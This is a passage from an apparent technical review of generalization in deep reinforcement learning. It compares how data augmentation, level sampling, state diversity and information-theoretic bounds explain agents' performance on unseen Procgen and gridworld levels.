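| StarPilot | 100 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 17.2 | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| StarPilot | 200 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 20.6 |
| Jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

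In BigFish, the gain from cropping shrank from 3.5 points to 2.4, or from 184% of PPO's score to 56%. In StarPilot, it grew from 2.3 points to 4.0, or from 13% to 20%. Cropping did not help in Jumper, where no augmentation beat PPO at 200 levels. Laskin and colleagues suggest this is because Jumper is a navigation game, in which the agent has to cope with new map layouts. Shifting or recolouring the picture doesn't create new layouts.

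The direction of the change depended more on the game than on the augmentation. Going from 100 to 200 levels improved PPO's performance relative to all eight augmentations in both BigFish and Jumper, but worsened it relative to seven of the eight in StarPilot. All eight comparisons in a game share the same PPO runs, so a few lucky or unlucky runs would shift them all in the same direction. PPO's score more than doubled in BigFish but rose by only 13% in StarPilot.

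Three runs are too few to rule out luck. The reported spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.6 for the fall of 1.1 points in BigFish and about 0.7 for the rise of 1.7 points in StarPilot. The table is therefore weak evidence for the fall and slightly better evidence for the rise.

### When 100 augmented levels beat 200 plain ones

Laskin and colleagues report that RAD trained on 100 levels did better than PPO trained on 200 in BigFish and StarPilot. They conclude that augmentation can be more effective than extra levels for learning representations that generalize.

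The comparison is less favourable to augmentation than it sounds, because only two of the 16 combinations of game and augmentation in these two games beat PPO trained on twice as many levels. In StarPilot, coloured cutout with 100 levels beat PPO with 200, but cropping only tied with it, at 20.3. The best of the eight augmentations was also chosen by its test score, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

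Even if the result were reliable, it would not favour invariance. A hundred levels shown at many offsets may contain more of the variation in the test levels than 200 levels shown at one offset, so coverage could also explain the result. Faster learning could explain it too, and the table has no training scores to check this. Laskin and colleagues did examine which parts of the image most activated the network, but only in simulated robot tasks.

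With 100 training levels, cropping had a level-equivalent gain of 100 levels in StarPilot and more than 100 in BigFish. We can't calculate the gain at 200 training levels because there are no PPO results for a larger set. The shrinking difference in BigFish is therefore compatible with a constant or even growing level-equivalent gain.

### Mixing images from different levels

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, argue that cropping and cutout add little diversity because each altered image stays close to its original. Their method, mixreg, instead blends two images from the same batch, which usually come from different levels:

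*s̃* = λ*s*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*s*ⱼ

*ỹ* = λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the images and *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are the numbers the network learns from. For PPO, these include the return the agent should expect and the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The agent can't average two button presses, so mixreg keeps the action from the image with the larger weight. Mixreg draws the weight λ from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so most blends look much like one of the two originals.

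Mixreg blends images from two levels and trains the network's outputs to change steadily between one image and the other, which makes it closer to regularization. Wang and colleagues describe it as increasing the diversity of the training data, but a test level never looks like two levels laid over each other, so mixreg does not obviously add coverage. It also does not train the network to ignore anything in particular.

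An ablation supports this reading. When Wang and colleagues blended only the images and kept the training signal of the dominant image, some games showed no improvement over PPO, so the new images alone were evidently not enough. They also compared about a million pairs of images and found that a mixreg agent's internal representation changed less sharply from one image to another.

In another experiment, they froze the layers that process the image and retrained only the outputs on the test levels. The mixreg agents did much better than the PPO agents. This suggests that the gain came partly from better visual features, though invariance or simply more effective training could have produced those features.

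Wang and colleagues tested mixreg with different numbers of training levels. It beat PPO at every number and needed fewer levels to reach the same score on unseen levels. They take this as evidence that mixreg increases training diversity, but smoother outputs or faster learning would also reduce the number of levels an agent needs. They do not discuss whether the advantage narrows as levels are added.

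In StarPilot, adding mixreg to L2, cropping or coloured cutout raised test scores further and reduced the gap. This contrasts with the small gain from combining methods in CoinRun and suggests that not all of these methods address the same problem.

### Penalizing a change in output

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in applying augmentation directly to PPO. PPO collects a batch of experience and then updates the policy on it several times. To correct for the fact that an older policy chose the actions, it weights each action by a ratio:

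π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*)

Before the first update, the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. RAD puts an altered image *f*(*s*) in the numerator and the original in the denominator. If the network responds differently to the two images, the ratio is wrong from the start, and a severe alteration can make it arbitrarily large.

The researchers' alternative, DrAC, calculates PPO's objective from the original images only. It then passes an altered copy of each image through the network and adds two penalties:

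*G*_π = KL[π(*a* | *s*) ‖ π(*a* | *f*(*s*))]

*G*_V = (*V*(*s*) − *V*(*f*(*s*)))²

The first penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for the two images. The second is the squared difference between the two predictions of the return, *V*. Training maximizes

*J*_DrAC = *J*_PPO − α(*G*_π + *G*_V)

with α set to 0.1. The outputs for the original image serve as fixed targets, so the penalties move the response to the altered image towards the response to the original and not the other way round.

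DrAC therefore trains directly for approximate invariance, at least on images from the training levels. Raileanu and colleagues also measured invariance by changing the backgrounds, and found that DrAC's policies reacted less than PPO's.

They compared DrAC with RAD in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, using greyscale images and random convolution, which recolours the image with a random filter. RAD did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC did about as well as PPO or better. Both methods used the same kinds of altered image, so coverage alone can't explain the difference. The faulty ratio may also account for some of the losses in the earlier RAD table, where random convolution cut the StarPilot score at 100 levels from 18.0 to 7.4. That drop could be due to a failure of training rather than a bad choice of invariance.

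### Better play or a smaller gap

Raileanu and colleagues tested DrAC on all 16 Procgen games, training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs. They expressed each score as a percentage of PPO's score in the same game and averaged over games. With cropping in every game, DrAC scored 133% on unseen levels and 113% on training levels. With the best augmentation for each game, it scored 138% and 120%.

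The best augmentations for DrAC were chosen by their scores on test levels, which favours the method. But another version of DrAC chose its augmentation during training, using only returns on the training levels, and scored 140% and 119%. Choosing by test scores therefore does not explain all of the gains.

The table covers seven of the games, using DrAC with the best augmentation for each. It splits the gain in each game the same way IMPALA's lead over Nature in CoinRun was split.

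| Game | PPO, training / unseen | DrAC, training / unseen | Gain on unseen levels | From a higher training score | From a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 / 4.0 | 13.1 / 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Plunder | 6.0 / 5.0 | 9.9 / 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 / 24.7 | 38.0 / 29.5 | 4.8 | 8.2 | −3.4 |
| Climber | 8.4 / 5.7 | 9.9 / 7.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Miner | 12.2 / 8.5 | 12.5 / 9.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
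| Heist | 7.1 / 2.4 | 6.8 / 4.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.7 | 8.3 / 6.6 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |

In BigFish, nearly all of the gain came from better play on the training levels. In StarPilot, the generalization gap widened. In Maze and Heist, the training score was slightly lower and the gap was much smaller, as we'd expect from a method that reduces overfitting. Cropping was the augmentation in all of these games except Climber and Miner, so the same augmentation seems to help in different ways in different games.

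This comparison excludes Dodgeball because PPO's printed score on that game's unseen levels, 11.7, is almost three times its training score and almost certainly a misprint for 1.7. DrAC scored higher than PPO on unseen levels in 14 of the other 15 games. In nine of those 14, its higher training score contributed more to the gain than the smaller gap between training and unseen levels did. As in CoinRun, a higher training score may partly reflect generalization between training levels.

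Augmentation can help even when there are no unseen levels. Laskin and colleagues also used RAD in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks where the agent is tested on the same task it trains on. RAD raised the scores of another learning algorithm about fourfold. In some tasks, placing the image at random in a frame two pixels taller and wider was enough, although this allows only nine positions. Such small shifts add very little variety, so the benefit probably came from easier learning.

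*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between two assumptions behind augmentation. The first is that the best action stays the same when the image changes, which should let an agent learn from less experience. The second is that the altered images resemble variation the agent will meet later, which should narrow the generalization gap. The first assumption corresponds to invariance and the second to coverage, but their effects don't separate cleanly, because an agent that ignores irrelevant features should also have a smaller gap.

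### Two studies that disagree about cropping

Wang and colleagues found that cropping, coloured cutout and random convolution all did worse than mixreg on 500 levels, and in some games worse than PPO. Raileanu and colleagues found a large average gain from cropping on 200 levels. The two studies differ in almost everything else besides the number of levels, so we can't conclude from them that the benefit of cropping had disappeared by 500 levels.

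| | Wang and colleagues | Raileanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Difficulty | Hard | Easy |
| Games | 6 | 16 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Runs | 3 | 10 |
| Cropping method | Enlarge to 75 × 75 pixels, then cut out 64 × 64 | Add 12 pixels to each side, then cut out 64 × 64 |

Training time alone could explain the disagreement. If cropping mainly speeds up learning, its advantage will be much larger after 25 million steps than after 200 million, when PPO has had time to catch up. The choice of games might be expected to have the opposite effect, favouring any method that reduces overfitting. Wang and colleagues left out three games with small gaps and two in which PPO did no better than random play, then drew six at random from the rest.

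The cropping methods also differ in whether they change the picture's scale. Adding a border and then cutting out a window shifts the picture without changing its scale, and one of the 625 possible windows is the original image. Enlarging the picture before cropping makes everything in it about 17% bigger, so unless the test images are also enlarged, the agent never trains at the scale it is tested on. Wang and colleagues suggest that augmentation may have created an extra mismatch between training and testing.

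Raileanu and colleagues wrote their own cropping code because they found a fault in the code released with RAD, which cut a 64-by-64 window out of a 64-by-64 image and so left the image unchanged. They found that their version worked significantly better than RAD's on Procgen. It isn't clear whether the published RAD results came from the faulty code. If they did, the cropped agents were ordinary PPO agents, which would make their large lead in BigFish hard to explain.

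Mixreg's results also count against the idea that extra levels make all such methods redundant, since we would then expect mixreg's advantage to shrink along with cropping's. In the DrAC study, with 200 easy levels, mixreg scored 115% of PPO on unseen levels, well below cropping. With 500 hard levels, Wang and colleagues found that mixreg beat both cropping and PPO by a large margin.

### Three level counts in the same study

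Zhang and Guo (2021), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, compared PPO, mixreg and their own method, PAADA, on 125, 250 and 500 levels. PAADA alters training images to lower PPO's objective as much as possible, with a penalty that keeps each altered image close to the original. It then replaces half of the images in each stretch of play with their altered versions. Zhang and Guo also combined PAADA with a form of mixing similar to mixreg. The table gives normalized scores on unseen levels, averaged over four games, where 1 is roughly the best possible score.

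| Training levels | PPO | mixreg | PAADA | PAADA with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Mixreg's advantage over PPO rose from 0.06 at 125 levels to 0.16 at 250, then fell to 0.11 at 500. The advantages of PAADA and the combined method also rose and then fell. Mixreg's score was three times PPO's at 125 and 250 levels but only 1.5 times PPO's at 500.

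By contrast, the level-equivalent gain did not shrink for either method between 125 and 250 training levels. By linear interpolation, mixreg was worth about 140 extra levels at 125. At 250 it was worth more than 250 extra levels, because it beat PPO trained on 500. PAADA alone was worth about 140 extra levels at 125 and about 160 at 250. We can't calculate the gain at 500 levels because there is no larger PPO run to compare with.

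The spread reported for these scores is across the last 100 rounds of testing, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained. Agents with more training levels also got more practice, because each round collected as many stretches of play as there were training levels. In total, they trained for about 98 million steps with 125 levels and 390 million with 500. That may help explain why PPO's score in FruitBot rose from −0.55 at 250 levels to 11.58 at 500. Zhang and Guo also adjusted the mixing weights in their combined method for each level count, so it was not quite the same method throughout.

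### The 2020 Procgen competition

A 2020 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference can be used to compare 200 training levels with an unlimited supply. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, by Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, reports the final scores of ten teams and a PPO baseline. Each entry trained for 8 million steps on each of 20 games, four of which the teams had never seen, and then played 1,000 random levels.

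The baseline scored 0.20 after training on 200 levels and 0.37 with unlimited levels. The winning team scored 0.61 and 0.77, leads of 0.41 and 0.40. The ten teams' average lead over the baseline was 0.28 with 200 levels and 0.32 with unlimited levels, so the gains did not disappear when levels were plentiful.

The winner's score with 200 levels was also far above the baseline's with unlimited levels, so its level-equivalent gain has no finite value. But 8 million steps is a short training run, and the winner's lead with unlimited levels shows that it learned much faster, so this isn't good evidence of a benefit that extra levels can't supply. The winning entry combined a successor to PPO with random shifts of the image, changes to the rewards and a search over training settings, so we can't attribute the lead to any one of them.

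The other entries give mixed evidence on augmentation. The runner-up on 200 levels scored 0.53 with ordinary PPO, L2 regularization and careful tuning, and found no benefit from augmentation, dropout or batch normalization. Mohanty and colleagues report that augmentation sometimes brought no significant gain once a team had tuned its network and algorithm. Part of the gain in other studies may therefore depend on a weak baseline.

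The two sets of scores are not perfectly matched. Teams could submit different code for 200 levels and for unlimited levels, and each final score is the best of three trials, which favors methods whose results vary more.

### How the scale can create or hide shrinkage

The winning entry's lead shrank, stayed the same or grew, depending on how we measure it.

| Measure of the winner's lead | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
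|---|---|---|
| Difference in score | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Ratio to the baseline's score | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Reduction in the distance to a perfect score | 51% | 63% |

These measures are all valid, but they measure different things. The ratio tends to fall as the baseline improves, because the same gain in points is a smaller share of a larger score. The reduction in distance suits games with a clear maximum, such as CoinRun, where a lead in percentage points had to shrink as scores approached 100%.

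A floor effect can hide a gain, just as a ceiling effect can. With 125 levels in Zhang and Guo's study, PPO scored 0.03, close to the bottom of the scale, and the other three methods each scored only 0.09. The agents may have had too few levels to learn much, in which case the small gains are weak evidence of how the methods compare. A gain can then grow as levels are added simply because scores are no longer so close to the bottom.

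The competition used the normalization from the original Procgen study:

normalized return = (*R* − *R*_min) / (*R*_max − *R*_min)

where *R*_min and *R*_max are fixed approximate bounds for each game. Raileanu and colleagues divided by PPO's score instead, which gives great weight to games in which PPO does badly. In Heist, the rise from 2.4 to 4.0 counts as a gain of 67%. Yet Keshari found that random play averages 3.15 on unseen Heist levels, so about half of that rise only brought the agent up to the level of random play.

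DrAC averaged 138% of PPO's score, and four games account for most of that gain. With the Dodgeball misprint corrected, DrAC scored between 167% and about 250% of PPO in BigFish, Plunder, Heist and Dodgeball, but averaged about 113% in the other 12 games. If PPO improved in those four games with more training levels, the average gain could shrink a lot even if the other results stayed the same. Raileanu and colleagues also report the median over all the games, 118.5%, which depends less on those four.

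### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has done little to settle this because the standard protocol still fixes the number of levels. *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes DrAC as a baseline but trains only on 200 easy levels. It reports the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of scores to limit the influence of extreme results. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) use the same 200 levels for their own methods.

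*A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 hard levels in eight games but, to save time, stops after 50 million steps. Wang and colleagues trained their agents for four times as long, so the shorter training would favor a method that mainly speeds up learning. The recent studies of average pooling compared 200 levels with the full range and found that the gain persisted, but they changed the network rather than the images.

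## Experiments that change the training data while the original levels stay fixed

An agent that trains on more levels usually sees more varied states too, so we can't tell from experiments that only add levels which of the two helped. Several studies keep the original levels and change where the agent starts in them or how often it plays each one. Others use the original levels to generate new levels or new experience.

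### Starting each episode somewhere new

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) varied the starting states without adding levels. Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with an exploration policy that ignores the reward and looks for unfamiliar states. After a random number of steps, from zero to a fixed maximum, the main agent takes over and plays as if the episode had started there. The main agent learns only from its own part of the episode. There is no exploration phase at test time.

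The main test of Explore-Go was Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms connected by narrow doorways, in which the agent has to reach a goal. Levels differ in the agent's starting position and direction and in the positions of the goal and doorways. Agents trained on 200 levels and were tested on 200 others, with 20 random seeds. Explore-Go raised scores on unseen levels for both PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the return from each action.

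PPO scored lower on the training levels with Explore-Go than without it, so better play in training can't explain the gain. Extra data can't explain it either, because the exploration steps counted toward the training budget, leaving the Explore-Go agent with less experience to learn from than the ordinary one. In simulated robot tasks, Explore-Go also helped agents that already used RAD, the image augmentation method. This suggests that varied states provide a benefit beyond that of altered images.

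Weltevrede and colleagues left out test levels that had the same doorways and goal as a training level and differed only in where the agent started. They call these levels reachable. An agent that had explored all of the training level would have visited every state in the reachable level and could succeed from memory. Every level they did test on had a combination of doorways and goal that no training level had, so exploration could not have shown the agent any state from the test. The agent may still have seen similar states, since two levels can differ only in the position of one doorway.

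### Why more exploration can help less

Yiding Jiang, Zico Kolter and Roberta Raileanu had already argued in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that agents should learn about parts of a level that they don't need for a good training score. In their example, the agent always starts in the top left corner of a grid during training but in the lower left corner at test time. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that the agent can reach the lower left corner during training. Coverage alone would therefore be enough for the agent to succeed at test time.

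The 2023 method runs many copies of the agent in parallel, which explore at different rates until training ends. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this part of the method in Four Rooms. They replaced the other parts with a simpler bonus for rarely tried actions, so the test was not a full replication. The agent that kept exploring tried more of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agent, but it generalized worse. Ordinary DQN with more exploration also generalized worse than Explore-Go.

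Their explanation is that Explore-Go makes what the agent learns more accurate. DQN calculates its training targets partly from its own predictions for the next state. An exploratory action often takes the agent to a state where it has never tried the action it would normally choose, so its prediction there is little better than a guess. Explore-Go reduces this problem because the agent continues playing from each new starting state and learns what its own choices lead to.

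The measurements fit this account. Both agents that explored more made less accurate predictions than the Explore-Go agent, averaged over all reachable states. But the methods also differ in which states they visit and how often, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully isolated the effect of accuracy.

### One teacher and three datasets

A later experiment, in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025), controls for accuracy better because all the new networks learn from the same trained agent. It uses policy distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the action probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). The teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go for 8 million steps in Four Rooms. It scored 0.92 on the training levels and 0.74 on unseen ones.

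The researchers collected three datasets from the training levels.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Teacher | The teacher's play from the usual starting states |
| Explore-Go | The teacher's play from states that an exploration policy had reached |
| Mixed | Half the teacher's usual play and half the play of an exploration policy |

They trained single students and ensembles of ten on each dataset, with 20 seeds. An ensemble acts on the average of its members' outputs.

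Students trained on the Explore-Go or Mixed data did significantly better on unseen levels than students trained on the Teacher data. On the training levels, the ensembles scored 0.92 with all three datasets, the same as the teacher. Because the levels, the teacher and the training score were the same in each case, the difference in test scores is strong evidence that the variety of states within levels itself affects generalization.

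Ensembles also beat single students on every dataset. In one comparison on unseen levels, a single student scored 0.72, the teacher 0.74, and an ensemble of ten students 0.84. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the ensemble's lead over the teacher is reliable, but the single student's deficit could be chance. An ensemble trained on the Explore-Go data also did significantly better than the teacher, and the whole procedure needed only about 12% more steps in the game than training the teacher.

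Coverage cannot explain the gain from averaging, because ten students train on the same data as one. Averaging probably helps because the students choose the same action where the data determine the right one but make different mistakes elsewhere, and some of those mistakes cancel out.

The researchers also trained students by behaviour cloning, in which the student copies the recorded actions and never sees the teacher's probabilities. Half of the recorded actions in the Mixed data came from the exploration policy, which earns no reward. An ensemble cloned from this data scored 0.91 on the training levels, almost as high as the others, but cloning from it gave considerably worse results on unseen levels. The same varied states had helped with distillation, so they evidently improve generalization only if the agent learns good actions for them.

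### Changing how often the agent plays each level

Ordinary training gives every level the same chance of being next. Prioritised level replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the set of levels but plays some of them more often. In its most successful form, it scores each level by how badly the agent predicts its own return there:

*S*ᵢ = average over the episode of |*V̂* − *V*ᵢ|

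Here *V̂* is the predicted return at each step and *V*ᵢ is the return the agent's policy actually earns from that point in level *i*. The probability of playing a level is

*P* = (1 − ρ)*P*_S + ρ*P*_R

where *P*_S favours levels with high scores, *P*_R favours levels the agent hasn't played recently, and ρ sets the balance between them.

Garcin and colleagues explain why playing some levels less often can help, even without adding new ones. Suppose two levels look the same apart from the background, and the agent's average return is 10 in one and 2 in the other. A network that ignores the background can do no better than predict 6 for both, which is off by 4 each time. It can remove the error only by recognizing which level it is in. A very small error is therefore a sign that the network has started to memorize the level, though it can also mean that the level is easy to predict. Playing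 that level less often gives the network less data to memorize.

In tests on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 easy levels and five seeds, prioritised replay narrowed the generalization gap, and the agent's internal representation contained less information about which level it was in. An earlier version of the work, *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023), reports that scores improved much more on unseen levels than on training levels. It concludes that prioritised replay helps mainly as regularization and only slightly by speeding up learning. Mixing in some uniform sampling widened the gap but left training scores about the same, which also suggests that the two benefits have different causes.

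Coverage is a less natural explanation here, because the method neither adds levels nor directs the agent toward new states within them. It could still increase coverage indirectly, because the levels whose returns the agent predicts badly may be the ones with the most states it hasn't seen.

Prioritised replay has a cost, because the levels the agent plays most may not be typical. In three of the 16 games, it did not improve scores on unseen levels and lowered them on training levels. Garcin and colleagues looked more closely at one of these games, Miner, and increased the number of training levels. With uniform sampling, the gap narrowed as scores on unseen levels rose. With prioritised replay, the gap narrowed because scores on the training levels fell. The agent still did well on the mix of levels it was actually playing, but that mix no longer resembled the full set. They measure the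 problem with a second quantity:

shift-induced gap = mean return on the mix of levels played − mean return on all training levels, weighted equally

The generalization gap alone would have made the result in Miner look like an improvement.

### Generating new levels from old ones

DRED combines prioritised replay with levels generated using only information from a fixed starting set. Garcin and colleagues tested it in a maze-like grid where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Moss tiles are more common near the goal and lava tiles farther away, so a good agent searches mossy areas first.

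The starting set had 512 levels. DRED trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each level into a short code and then reconstructs it, to learn what these levels have in common. It makes a new level by blending the codes of two starting levels and decoding the result. It discards any new level that the agent fails to solve in a few trial runs, and it relies more on generated levels as training goes on.

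On 2,048 held-out levels, DRED earned 1.2 times the return of the next best baseline. The lead was larger on unusual layouts that would almost never occur in the starting set, where DRED solved about twice as many levels as the next best method, and on levels with nine times the area, where it solved three times as many. Success on these larger levels does not necessarily show that the agent learned a general rule about moss, because the agent sees only nearby tiles and a large level consists mostly of views that smaller levels also contain.

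Other baselines generated levels without trying to match the starting set. One chose the features of each level at random, and another repeatedly made small edits to high-scoring levels. These methods could supply far more than 512 different levels, and their generalization gaps were small, but the agents did poorly on both the starting levels and the held-out ones. A random generator can put moss far from the goal and lava next to it, so an agent that trains on such levels has no reason to follow moss and may learn to ignore this important feature.

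Garcin and colleagues also tested a version of DRED that made random edits instead of using the autoencoder. It beat every method except the full version. But performance dropped significantly when they didn't phase in the generated levels gradually, so levels that drift from the target distribution seem to do the most harm early in training, and having many levels doesn't guarantee good coverage.

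### Generalizing from a single context

If the rules of a task are known, an agent can get data for new contexts without playing in them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* does this for physical systems, where the context might be the strength of gravity or a target speed. Suppose the agent takes an action in the training context, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′. The method estimates what would have happened if the context had differed by a small amount Δ*c*:

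*s̄*′ = *s*′ + (∂*T*/∂*c*) Δ*c*

*r̄* = *r* + (∂*R*/∂*c*) Δ*c* + (∂*R*/∂*s*′)(∂*T*/∂*c*) Δ*c*

The function *T* gives the next state, and the function *R* gives the reward. The last term is included because a change in the next state can also change the reward. The agent then trains on the altered experience, with the altered context as part of its input.

The method needs strong assumptions. The agent must know the context, which must take values in a continuous range and stay fixed during each episode. Transitions and rewards must be deterministic and change smoothly with the context, and the derivatives used in the equations must be available. For a given policy, the paper proves that the error in the predicted return grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. These assumptions suit many simulated physical systems but not Procgen, where neighbouring seeds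 can produce unrelated levels.

The experiments compared ten policies trained with each of three methods: the new method, ordinary training, and local domain randomization, which collects real experience from nearby contexts in the simulator. In a pendulum task with varying gravity and target torque, the new method and domain randomization both consistently beat ordinary training. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to run at a target speed, those two methods did nearly as well for targets between 0 and 2 as at the training speed, while the ordinary agent began to do worse. Above 2.6, the ordinary agent did best. Errors in the new method's estimated data can't fully explain why it fell behind, because domain randomization uses exact data and did even worse than the new method there.

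Coverage more directly explains the method's success in the cheetah task, because the altered experience simulates target speeds that the agent never trained on. Invariance to the context does not explain it, since the agent has to run differently when the target speed changes. The number of training contexts does not reflect this added variety, because it stayed at one throughout.

### Whether varied states teach an invariance

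More varied states, like added levels, may teach an agent to ignore irrelevant features. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with a small cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm.

An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can learn to choose its action by colour. If it also visits the other arms in each level, it sees every colour with every correct action, so only position reliably predicts which way to move. In the experiment with 100 seeds, ordinary PPO learned all four training levels perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour. With Explore-Go, the agent generalized to the new colour.

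The extra states showed the agent more combinations of colour and position, but no new colours. The added combinations were enough to make the agent ignore colour.

It is less clear that the same thing happens in Four Rooms. An agent there can't ignore the doorways or the goal, because they determine the best route. If it always started from the same state, it could recognize the layout and repeat a memorized route. With many starting states, the agent needs different moves from different positions in the same layout, so memorized routes should be less useful. But we can't tell from higher test scores whether the policy has become invariant to anything in particular. Weltevrede and colleagues note that Four Rooms has no obvious symmetry for an agent to exploit. Their simulated robot-arm task does have a rotational symmetry, but random extra starting poses helped about as much as poses chosen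 to match it. The benefit of varied states therefore does not seem to depend on showing the agent a specific invariance.

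## What mathematical results say about invariance and coverage

Most experiments so far fit both the invariance and the training-diversity explanations. A 2020 theorem suggests one reason, because its formula contains both the number of training levels and the policy's dependence on them. In a 2025 theorem, coverage limits the invariance an agent can learn.

### A bound on the generalization gap

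Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that

gap ≤ √(2*D*² *I*(*L*; π) / |*L*|)

where the gap is an average over random draws of the training levels. *L* is the set of training levels, |*L*| is the number of levels in it, and π is the policy the agent learns from them. *D* is the width of the range of possible expected returns, so if returns run from 0 to 10, *D* is 10. *I*(*L*; π) is the level information, measured as the mutual information between the levels and the policy. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is zero if the agent would have learned the same policy from any other set of levels.

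The proof relies on a supervised learning result from *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017). If someone picks a policy without looking at the training levels, its average return on *n* levels differs from its true average only by chance, and the typical difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. But training favours policies that happen to suit the training levels, so their training scores tend to be too high. Xu and Raginsky showed that this excess is on average at most √(2*I*) times their limit on the chance variation.

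Coverage enters the formula through |*L*| and invariance through *I*. An agent that has learned to ignore backgrounds, for example, can't use them to recognize a level. Only the ratio of *I* to |*L*| matters, so cutting the level information to a tenth has the same effect on the bound as training on ten times as many levels.

Garcin and colleagues use the same formula but define *I* by how well the agent's training level can be identified from the policy's action probabilities. The maximum value of *I* is the natural logarithm of the number of levels, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

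| Training levels | Level information | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.3 nats (level fully revealed) | 0.23*D* |
| 2,000 | 7.6 nats (level fully revealed) | 0.087*D* |
| 200 | 0.76 nats | 0.087*D* |

With 200 levels, reducing the level information from 5.3 nats to about 0.76 would give the same bound as training on 2,000 fully revealed levels.

### Information about one level or about the whole set

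These figures show how levels and information trade off, but they are not guarantees. The proof requires the information that the learned policy carries about the whole training set, which can be far larger than the information about a single level. Suppose a generator can make a million levels and a policy reveals exactly which 200 the agent trained on. The policy then carries about 1,900 nats, and the bound becomes 4.4*D*, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed *D*. The bound is informative only when the policy carries less than half a nat per training level.

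The 2018 CoinRun results show that the single-level version can fail. CoinRun agents either solve a level or don't, so *D* is 100 percentage points. The table compares the bound for fully revealed levels with the gaps that Cobbe and colleagues measured.

| Training levels | Single-level bound | Gap, Nature network | Gap, IMPALA network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 15.8 | 27.3 | 18.9 |
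| 1,000 | 11.8 | 23.2 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 8.7 | 17.1 | 6.9 |

The Nature network's gap is larger than the supposed upper bound in every row. Using the constant from Xu and Raginsky's theorem would halve the bound, so the gap would exceed it by even more.

A good maze agent turns differently in each maze, so its actions reveal a lot about which maze it is in. But it might have learned the same policy from a different set of mazes, in which case the policy reveals little about the training set. Information about the whole training set is therefore a better measure of memorization than information about the current maze.

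Neither kind directly measures invariance. An untrained network carries no information about the training levels, yet its random weights can make its output change whenever the background does. A fall in level information also doesn't rule out coverage as the explanation, since adding levels or altering images can cause the same fall.

### Why training rewards recognizing the level

Bertran and colleagues also proved that the best policy for a finite set of levels can recognize each level and exploit what it knows about that level. They compare this to speedrunning, in which a player who has memorized a game finishes it as fast as possible, for example by taking a running jump without seeing the landing spot.

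They tested this in CoinRun, where a solved level is worth 10 points. An agent trained on 500 levels scored 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on unseen ones, while an agent trained on unlimited levels scored 9.14 and 9.05. When the second agent solved one of the 500 levels, it took an average of 4.65 more steps than the first, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. This fits the speedrunning account, although the difference varied a lot between levels.

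To fix this, they divided the 500 levels into groups and trained a separate policy for each on top of a shared representation. Actions came from the average of these policies, so no policy could rely on behavior that worked only in its own group. This raised the score on unseen levels to 8.23.

On unseen levels, L2 regularization moved the policy much closer to that of the agent trained on unlimited levels, cutting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two from 0.57 to 0.19. But the score rose only from 7.47 to 7.49, so even a large move towards a more general policy may not help the agent solve more levels.

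### Why a bound on the gap does not bound the score

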